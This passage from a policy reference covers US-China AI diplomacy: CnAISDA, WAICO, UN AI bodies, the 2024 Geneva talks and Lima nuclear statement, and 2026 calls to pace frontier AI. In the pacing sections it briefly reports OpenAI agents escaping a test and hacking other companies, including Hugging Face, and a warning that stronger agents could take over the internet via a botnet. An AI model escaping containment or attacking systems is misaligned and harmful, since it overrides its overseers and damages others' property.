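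Whether the United States signed has depended largely on who was president. The Biden administration signed everything in the table that came up during its term. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still endorsed the declaration. More than 80 countries endorsed it, and its measures are all voluntary. China and the United States have both signed three of the seven documents in the table, and the most recent of those three commits them to the least.

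### CnAISDA

China had no equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes until February 2025, when Chinese experts presented CnAISDA at an event around the Paris summit. Its Chinese name puts "development" before *anquan*, while the English name puts "safety" first.

CnAISDA brings together institutions that already worked on AI, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank. A foreign government that wants to talk to Chinese safety researchers can therefore use one contact instead of five or six. Some people associated with CnAISDA, such as Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, are also prominent in IDAIS.

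The CnAISDA network has no power to regulate companies, demand access to a model or delay a release. The British and American institutes also began by relying on companies to cooperate. The larger difference is that those institutes have their own staff who test models and publish results, such as CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. CnAISDA does not appear to have published a test of any model under its own name, though two of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's think tank, run their own tests.

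To compare results with Chinese testers, American officials would therefore need to deal with a CnAISDA member institution, and probably with the ministry above it. CnAISDA is also outside the international network of safety institutes that the United States helped found in November 2024. The network's members have run joint testing exercises, which would have been the obvious place for American and Chinese evaluators to learn each other's methods.

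### WAICO

Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the day he presented the Action Plan in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. In June 2026, when the Chinese government published a white paper on global governance, it was still preparing the organisation and inviting others to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

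On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. Twelve of the countries were Asian and ten were African, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

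State broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Sudan and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November there were 38 founding members. No G7 or EU member had signed in July, and none appears to have joined since.

The agreement sets out WAICO's purposes, structure, decision procedures and membership rules. Before the organisation began work, CCTV described its three priorities. One is to help developing countries gain AI skills and services. Another is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage joint industrial projects and open-source software. The third is to support the UN's role in AI governance. The agreement lists safety among its aims, but the three priorities include neither safety work nor the guidelines that Ma had mentioned a year earlier.

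CCTV also assured countries that membership would bring no "unnecessary constraints" on their AI development and would not affect their work with others. That makes joining easy for a country like Indonesia, which does not want to choose between Washington and Beijing. It also makes WAICO unlikely to enforce a red line, since any member whose companies crossed it could call the penalty an unnecessary constraint.

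China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. It is unclear whether the agreement was in force by the end of November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

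WAICO's members had already met in Beijing by then, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Besides Iran's proposal for an ethics department, an Iranian diplomat asked for affordable access to computing power and models for every country, criticised "unilateral coercive measures", and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed 168 schoolchildren. Such speeches by members would make it hard for an American president to join the organisation.

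Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote an article for the People's Daily inviting the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relayed the South China Morning Post. At the Shenzhen talks, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

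The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in late 2025 to keep the supply of chips and other AI components out of Chinese hands, and the European Union has joined it. Beijing has asked the EU to join WAICO too, and the European Commission has told national experts about the offer, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo, which cited a Brussels news service. China objected to "exclusive groups" in 2023 and can fairly say that WAICO is open to everyone. In practice, the members of the two groups already look like two camps, although WAICO's rules would allow a country to belong to both.

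### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

WAICO is not part of the UN, although China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence without recommending policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Both deal only with civilian AI.

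China had endorsed both bodies in its Action Plan a month before the vote. But in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative argued that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate.

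Two of the panel's 40 members nevertheless come from American universities, and two are Chinese, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Yoshua Bengio is also a member. The panel therefore gives Chinese and American experts a place to agree on evidence, much as Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* does, although the US government has refused to support either in its current form.

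The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) describes it as the first meeting on AI governance under UN auspices. China held the WAICO ceremony nine days later. Chinese officials present the two as complementary, and WAICO's promises to support the UN are consistent with that. But China, one of 193 members in the UN, proposed WAICO, hosts it and keeps its treaty, and China's AI industry is far larger than any other WAICO member's.

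Although the US administration voted against the panel, it agreed in September 2026 to a direct dialogue with Beijing, where it does not have to negotiate with Iran or explain its position to other countries.

### What China is trying to achieve

Analysts who take China's concern about risk at face value have some good evidence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that Chinese leaders' views on AI safety were changing quickly, as senior scientists and policy advisers began to discuss catastrophic risks. The 2023 Initiative called for human control of AI before most Western governments had taken a position on it, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration although many British politicians objected to its presence at the summit.

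A government gives up little by signing such texts. Domestic rules are a better test of its position because they impose burdens on its own companies, and China's are stricter than anything in American federal law. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to keep its output in line with socialist values. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

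These rules mainly protect the Party's control of information. They do not apply to models that a company develops or uses only internally, so a laboratory could train a system with dangerous hacking skills without having to test it. The government has also published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version, released in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI and the risk that AI could help people make biological and nuclear weapons. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025.

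The domestic rules therefore support a modest version of Sheehan's view. Officials have studied the risk of losing control and written it into guidance, but the rules with penalties deal mostly with content, data and fraud. China's international texts have the same balance, which suggests that China is sincere about a kind of *anquan* that only partly overlaps with what American safety researchers mean by "safety".

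The most common view abroad is that China wants influence, especially among developing countries. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, saw the plan as a sign that China wants to shape global AI governance. The Italian newspaper La Verità ran the headline *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe lags behind"). *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, a commentary in The Business Times, warned the West against dismissing WAICO as theatre, since the organisation does not need formal authority to shape how countries use AI.

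That argument is convincing because the influence would come through ordinary business. A ministry that trains its staff in China, runs its services on a Chinese open model and follows technical standards written with Chinese help has reasons to keep buying Chinese technology. It may also support China in votes on standards at the ITU. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places in July 2026, and one of WAICO's priorities is matching buyers with suppliers. WAICO's founding members are almost exactly the countries one would expect if China's aim were to gain this kind of influence.

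China's offers of AI training can help developing countries while also increasing its influence. These countries have little say at the companies that build frontier models, and many would probably welcome training from either China or the United States. More than 140 states, including the United States, supported China's resolution on capacity-building. The United States weakened its own case by voting against the UN panel, which almost every other country wanted, and this left China as the panel's more prominent supporter.

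A third explanation is that China wants to loosen American chip controls. InfoCom treats the dispute over access to technology as the main background to Xi's July speech, and La Verità reports that he criticised semiconductor restrictions in the speech. The timing of the 2023 Initiative, Li's request for free trade in equipment and the repeated objections to barriers are consistent with this explanation. Iran's speech in Beijing shows that some members want WAICO to take up the same cause.

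This would be a weak practical plan, because none of these texts obliges the United States to sell anything, and the countries that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools are not in WAICO. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States had approved for sale, because it wants them to use Chinese chips. The complaints are more useful for persuading other countries not to join American restrictions. Chinese developers rent computing power elsewhere in Asia, so the attitudes of governments such as Indonesia's may matter more to Chinese companies than any UN vote.

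American negotiators mainly need to know whether China will cooperate on safety without getting technology in return. China's published texts link the two, giving development and *anquan* (safety and security) equal weight and treating restrictions as a danger in themselves. Its conduct has been more flexible. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023. In November 2024, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Biden administration had not relaxed the chip controls, which it tightened again a few weeks later.

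## The government talks of 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and announced no agreement. In November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Woodside, November 2023

The two presidents met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. China had suspended military and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and relations worsened further when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. Much of the summit was spent restoring old contacts, such as calls between military commanders, and the AI talks were one of the few new items.

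According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reported that they agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". Only the American account stated a purpose for the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement modest and found the Chinese version vaguer.

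The Chinese account also reported that Biden was ready to strengthen cooperation on AI, an offer missing from the American account. In the same Chinese account, Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests, and asked Biden to lift the sanctions. The United States had tightened its chip controls four weeks earlier. The two governments therefore left Woodside with different ideas of what the talks were for.

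Biden's team had also hoped for a pledge on nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quotes an expert at an American technology policy group as saying that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI away from such weapons. But the summit produced no formal discussions on the subject. According to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Biden's aides said his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

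### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met behind closed doors on 14 May 2024. The American account is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs translated the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account. Another English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), is on the Chinese government's website.

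| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council, and Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others present | Department of Commerce | Ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Party's foreign affairs office |
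| Description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Global governance | Build a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Make the UN the main channel and agree on a global framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

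The two accounts share little beyond the statement that AI brings both opportunities and risks. The talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. According to Geopolitechs, the American complaint probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

Four participants later described the meeting less favorably to the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

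Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations, with the Americans bringing technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese bringing foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. That is only partly right, because the Chinese delegation also included the ministries and the regulator that deal with AI companies. The more important difference was who led. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady those relations, as it had seen earlier climate talks.

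Chhabra and Center both worked on technology and national security. Chhabra had also helped design the chip controls, and the Commerce Department, which administers them, had sent officials. The Chinese delegation could therefore complain directly to people responsible for the controls.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also describe a mismatch, but they write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. That is probably wrong, because neither government listed a defence ministry among the participants or mentioned military AI in its account. Sullivan and Wang were handling the nuclear question separately.

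### Why there was no second round

Both governments had signalled that they wanted to continue the talks. Geopolitechs reported that they later agreed to hold a second meeting, probably when Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, but it never took place. Neither government seems to have explained why.

Sullivan's account suggests one reason. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang believed in the idea and had authorised the talks, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take years. They associated loss of control with the American pursuit of AGI, which mattered less to China because it was mostly trying to spread AI through its economy.

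Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested in AGI. He thinks that China was behind because it lacked computing power and that its technologists follow American work closely. If he is right, the officials in Geneva may have played down a danger that Chinese researchers already understood. IDAIS had presented its red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing two months before the meeting, so at least some of the government had heard the argument.

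The American election in November 2024 probably mattered too, since Beijing had little reason to work out details with an administration that might soon be gone. But Xi agreed to the nuclear statement after Biden's party had lost, so the election cannot be the whole explanation. It was also unclear what officials would discuss at a second meeting. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the officials in Geneva identified critical areas of risk needing more work, but the two governments never published a list of them.

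### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time on 16 November 2024 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Peru, eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Reuters reported, in an article carried by Dawn, that the Chinese government's summary "echoed this point". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to a White House transcript.

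The statement covers the order to launch. It would be hard to reconcile with a system that fired missiles automatically when it detected an attack. It does not cover other roles AI could play in a nuclear crisis, such as early warning, intelligence analysis, target selection or advising a leader.

The Lima statement requires a human to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but an AI system's mistake could still cause a nuclear war. The system could wrongly report incoming missiles and recommend a launch, and a president with ten minutes to decide could approve it. The Pentagon went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising that a person would take part in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

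The presidents did not define "human control" or say how either country could check the other's compliance. That would require access to a nuclear command system, which is among the most secret things either country has. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two declarations were not a formal agreement, and that the governments had negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that each already favoured.

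On other military uses of AI, the presidents said only that their countries should weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". They set no limits on the autonomous weapons that scholars had been discussing in unofficial talks.

### Why the smallest commitment succeeded

Even the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate. "With the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit," Sullivan writes. He explains that Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

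China has also long resisted talks about its nuclear forces, seeing little reason to discuss limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than America's. It had roughly 500 warheads in early 2024, up from 410 a year earlier, while the American stockpile had 3,708, according to figures cited by RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school. The two governments resumed official nuclear arms talks in November 2023, but these soon stalled, Reuters reported in an article carried by ThePrint.

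The Lima statement avoided that dispute because it did not limit or count anything. It also required nothing of Chinese companies, did not involve chips and needed no inspectors. Above all, a leader has strong reasons to keep the power to launch nuclear weapons whatever a rival does, so the promise was worth keeping even if neither president trusted the other. Each side would have more reason to break a promise not to build a powerful AI system.

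The United States had committed to human control of nuclear weapons two years before the Lima summit, and China's military had not, so the main American gain was Beijing's public commitment. Six months before the summit, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Scharre (2024)).

Former officials still regard nuclear risk as one of the few subjects on which talks could work. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former diplomat, asked seven Americans who had taken part in official dialogues with China to rate 12 possible topics for AI talks in 2026. Only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software scored above 50% for feasibility. Kimmel found the seven through professional contacts, so the result is only a rough guide. Six people involved in unofficial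 talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. It is weaker evidence that they could agree on anything that required them to give something up, since it probably didn't lead either country to change any weapon or procedure.

### The dispute over chips

American officials had told reporters before the Geneva meeting that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese officials raised them anyway. In its published position, China treats access to technology as part of AI governance, so to Beijing it made little sense to discuss the dangers of AI with a government that was trying to keep China from developing it. Sullivan said the Chinese "naturally" regard any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap.

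Some people have suggested a "chips for safety" exchange, in which the United States would relax its chip controls if China promised stronger safety measures. The Biden administration rejected the idea in 2024, and Singer thinks it was right to. The United States could not take back chips it had delivered, and it would struggle to confirm that Chinese laboratories were keeping their promises. Advanced chips can also train military systems.

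MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of safety talks, and say Washington should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models, as Beijing suspects it would. RSIS doubted that governments could fully separate AI from the rest of the relationship, and the events of 2024 partly support both views. In August Sullivan told Wang in Beijing that the United States would keep restricting advanced technology, and Wang called for "clear boundaries for national security", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024).

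Less than three months later, Xi accepted the nuclear statement without any relief on chips. In Geneva, though, the Americans had asked for serious work on dangers that Chinese officials considered remote. Refusing to discuss chips was defensible, but it left the Americans with nothing to offer except a shared interest that the Chinese did not yet feel.

### How each side judged the talks

Sullivan accepts that Geneva "didn't produce any significant results" but thinks it was important that the meeting happened at all. Singer, who supports new talks, considers the meeting a failure. Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University, suggested at the time that the test of success would be whether the talks continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a newsletter item. The talks did not continue, so they failed that test.

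Kimmel writes that past dialogues have turned into "energetic airings of grievances", which matches participants' accounts of the Geneva talks. But the Americans brought a grievance too, China's misuse of AI.

Critics in Washington make a harsher argument, which Kimmel reports without fully accepting. They think China gives up very little in direct talks and gains from long ones, because talking postpones any change to the status quo. They can point to the 2015 promise by Xi and Barack Obama not to support hackers who steal trade secrets for commercial gain, which did not last, partly because neither government would let the other judge its intentions.

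The AI talks of 2024, however, do not seem to have slowed American policy, though they wasted some officials' time and perhaps raised false hopes. The United States tightened its chip controls again in December, a few weeks after the Lima meeting, and in January 2025 it proposed limits on chip sales to most of the world. Chinese developers also kept releasing models.

Chinese state media presented the same meetings as evidence of China's goodwill. In China Daily's *Talks open window for cooperation*, Xu and Yang (2024) described the Geneva dialogue as a platform for the two countries to learn from each other's regulations. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for obstructing cooperation. It treated the complaint about American restrictions as a legitimate part of the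 agenda.

After the Lima meeting, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson described the presidents' conversation as candid and constructive and noted that Xi had met Biden "upon request", meaning that the Americans had asked to meet (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024)). Xi also named four red lines for the incoming administration, including China's right to development, a phrase Chinese diplomats often use when they object to export controls.

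### What happened in January 2025

During the transition, Sullivan told Trump's team that they "should really pick up that dialogue". He found them "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not particularly interested. The channel had no staff, schedule or treaty behind it, so the new administration did not need to abolish anything. The channel had depended on a few White House and State Department officials, who left with Biden.

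Geopolitechs describes Washington as lukewarm about AI safety talks after Trump's return, while chip exports and computing power dominated the negotiations. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and in July it said it would allow the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. A year earlier, Washington had refused to make a similar trade of chip access for AI safety.

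Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement. But Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua centre that holds a dialogue with Brookings, noted in September 2026 that the two leading AI powers had gone two years without a formal meeting on AI. Officials in Washington started looking for a new channel in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

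## The 2026 calls to slow AI development together

In the summer of 2026, while American officials were looking for a new channel to Beijing, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare a way for all the leading developers to slow down together. In September the head of Anthropic argued that the slowdown should begin, and that it would eventually have to include China. Such a joint limit on development is the most demanding form of cooperation, and the main objection is that neither country could check whether the other was keeping to it.

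### The July open letter

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked into other companies. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might need "the option to buy time". But competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

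The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought it drew so many signatures because people who considered a slowdown premature could still sign. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories did not mention China, although an international effort without China would leave out the main competitor.

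Anthropic's employees provided a little under half of the signatures. A count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduced, found 546 signatories at Anthropic on the evening of the first day, or 9.8% of the staff listed on LinkedIn. OpenAI had 350 (3.3%) and Google 199 (1.9%). About 96% of the three companies' employees had not signed, though many of them may not have been asked. Senior staff were better represented. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence among the large American developers, Elon Musk's xAI.

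OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI expected that the world would at some point need to pace the development of frontier models, and its founders had already suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability in 2023. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wanted more openness about training and internal use within the United States first, because without that information the public could not decide how fast AI should advance. He also thought the country should urgently build the capacity for verifiable international coordination.

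Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the signatories were understating the danger. He welcomed their admission that society might need to buy time. But he thought "security measures" would be useless against a superintelligent system that was already improving itself, and that the phrase made the problem sound more manageable than it is.

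### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called on companies to start slowing the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei had seen little point in similar earlier proposals, such as a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

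Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI systems had been speeding up the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He acknowledged that the attack had hurt nobody and cost little, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than those, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

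His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
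- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic promised to admit them regardless of what its competitors did, and by November it had begun working with some evaluators. Agreements between companies on the pace of progress would need government support because of competition law.

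Amodei wanted to slow AI development without letting China overtake the United States. He supported continued controls on chips and chipmaking tools, action against smuggling and the rental of foreign data centres, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation. He thought widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate limits.

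The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement in Amodei's proposal, starting with the narrowest, a ban on AI help for making biological weapons. The next levels are required testing of powerful models before release, then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and finally a full pause, which he thought unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

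The timetable is the weakest part of the plan. If American agents could do severe damage within six to 12 months, and Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, Chinese agents could do the same within about 10 to 20 months, well before the end of the three to five years the plan gives the United States to build its lead. Tighter export controls might lengthen the gap, but it would have to grow a great deal for the timetable to work. Qian's interviews also suggest that officials in Washington might never consider the lead large enough.

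In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He still wanted coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He wrote that stopping or pausing AI would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

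Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gave no argument for his claim that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. A slowdown of a year or two may be enough if Amodei is right, but if more care would not solve the problem, developers would still face it afterward.

### How the other companies answered

Altman agreed with the essay, said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to let independent evaluators into the company. He had already told a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

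Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support within two days of the essay. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. That approach leaves each company to judge its own product, which Amodei thought insufficient when competitors are close behind.

On 23 September Altman and his main competitor, Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council and warned that AI could put everyone at risk, AP reported. Altman had made a similar appeal in a speech to Chinese scientists in Beijing three years earlier. The council was unlikely to agree on limits, since the United States and China can each veto its decisions and the Trump administration had already rejected international control of AI there.

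Critics suspected the companies of self-interest, especially because Anthropic was preparing to go public. The New Indian Express cited the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The theory explains some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Controls on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a small company would struggle to host a team of evaluators. But a limit on progress at the frontier would hurt the leaders most, because followers could use the time to catch up.

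### Trump's answer

On 13 September, Donald Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to The New Indian Express, he also called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter.

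Alberto reports in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman answered Trump indirectly by suggesting that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto thought the United States could slow down without losing its lead because China was too far behind. The evidence from 2026 supports this only for a slowdown of a few months.

Later in September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, it encouraged the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and called for embedded evaluators. Within weeks of rejecting Amodei's argument, the administration had therefore accepted much of what he wanted done inside the United States, but not a limit on the speed of AI development. The accord was only "morally binding", so it did not change competition law, though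 companies could reasonably expect this administration not to sue them for talking to each other about safety.

The New Indian Express compares these positions with a mathematical model of a race between two countries, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the countries are that the prize exists. Both countries may pause, or both may race. Both may want to pause while each fears that the other will not, as in the second column of the table at the start of this reference. In the fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind rushes to overtake it.

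The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei was planning for Subversion, because he assumed that China would keep going and wanted export controls to stop it from catching up. In the model, Subversion ends when the country that is behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. That would favour showing Beijing evidence of incidents, which Amodei mentioned only briefly. Chip controls may still matter, since they presumably affect the size of the gap, but they don't convince Chinese leaders that the danger is real. Trump's statement that the winner takes everything makes matters worse in this model, because a larger prize leaves less room for an agreement that both countries would want to keep.

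### Beijing's answer

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September, ten days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Asked about the essay, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI. He said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported that the ministry also wanted AI development to be "open and inclusive".

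In his reported remarks, Guo complained about confrontation but neither accepted nor rejected limiting the pace of development, though some headlines presented this as a rejection of a slowdown. The government could still discuss limits later, in talks where it would have an equal say.

The state newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions for containing China. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei asked for restrictions on China and cooperation with it in the same essay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

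There were signs of more concern elsewhere in China. The head of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", it is unclear whether he was thinking of systems that escape control.

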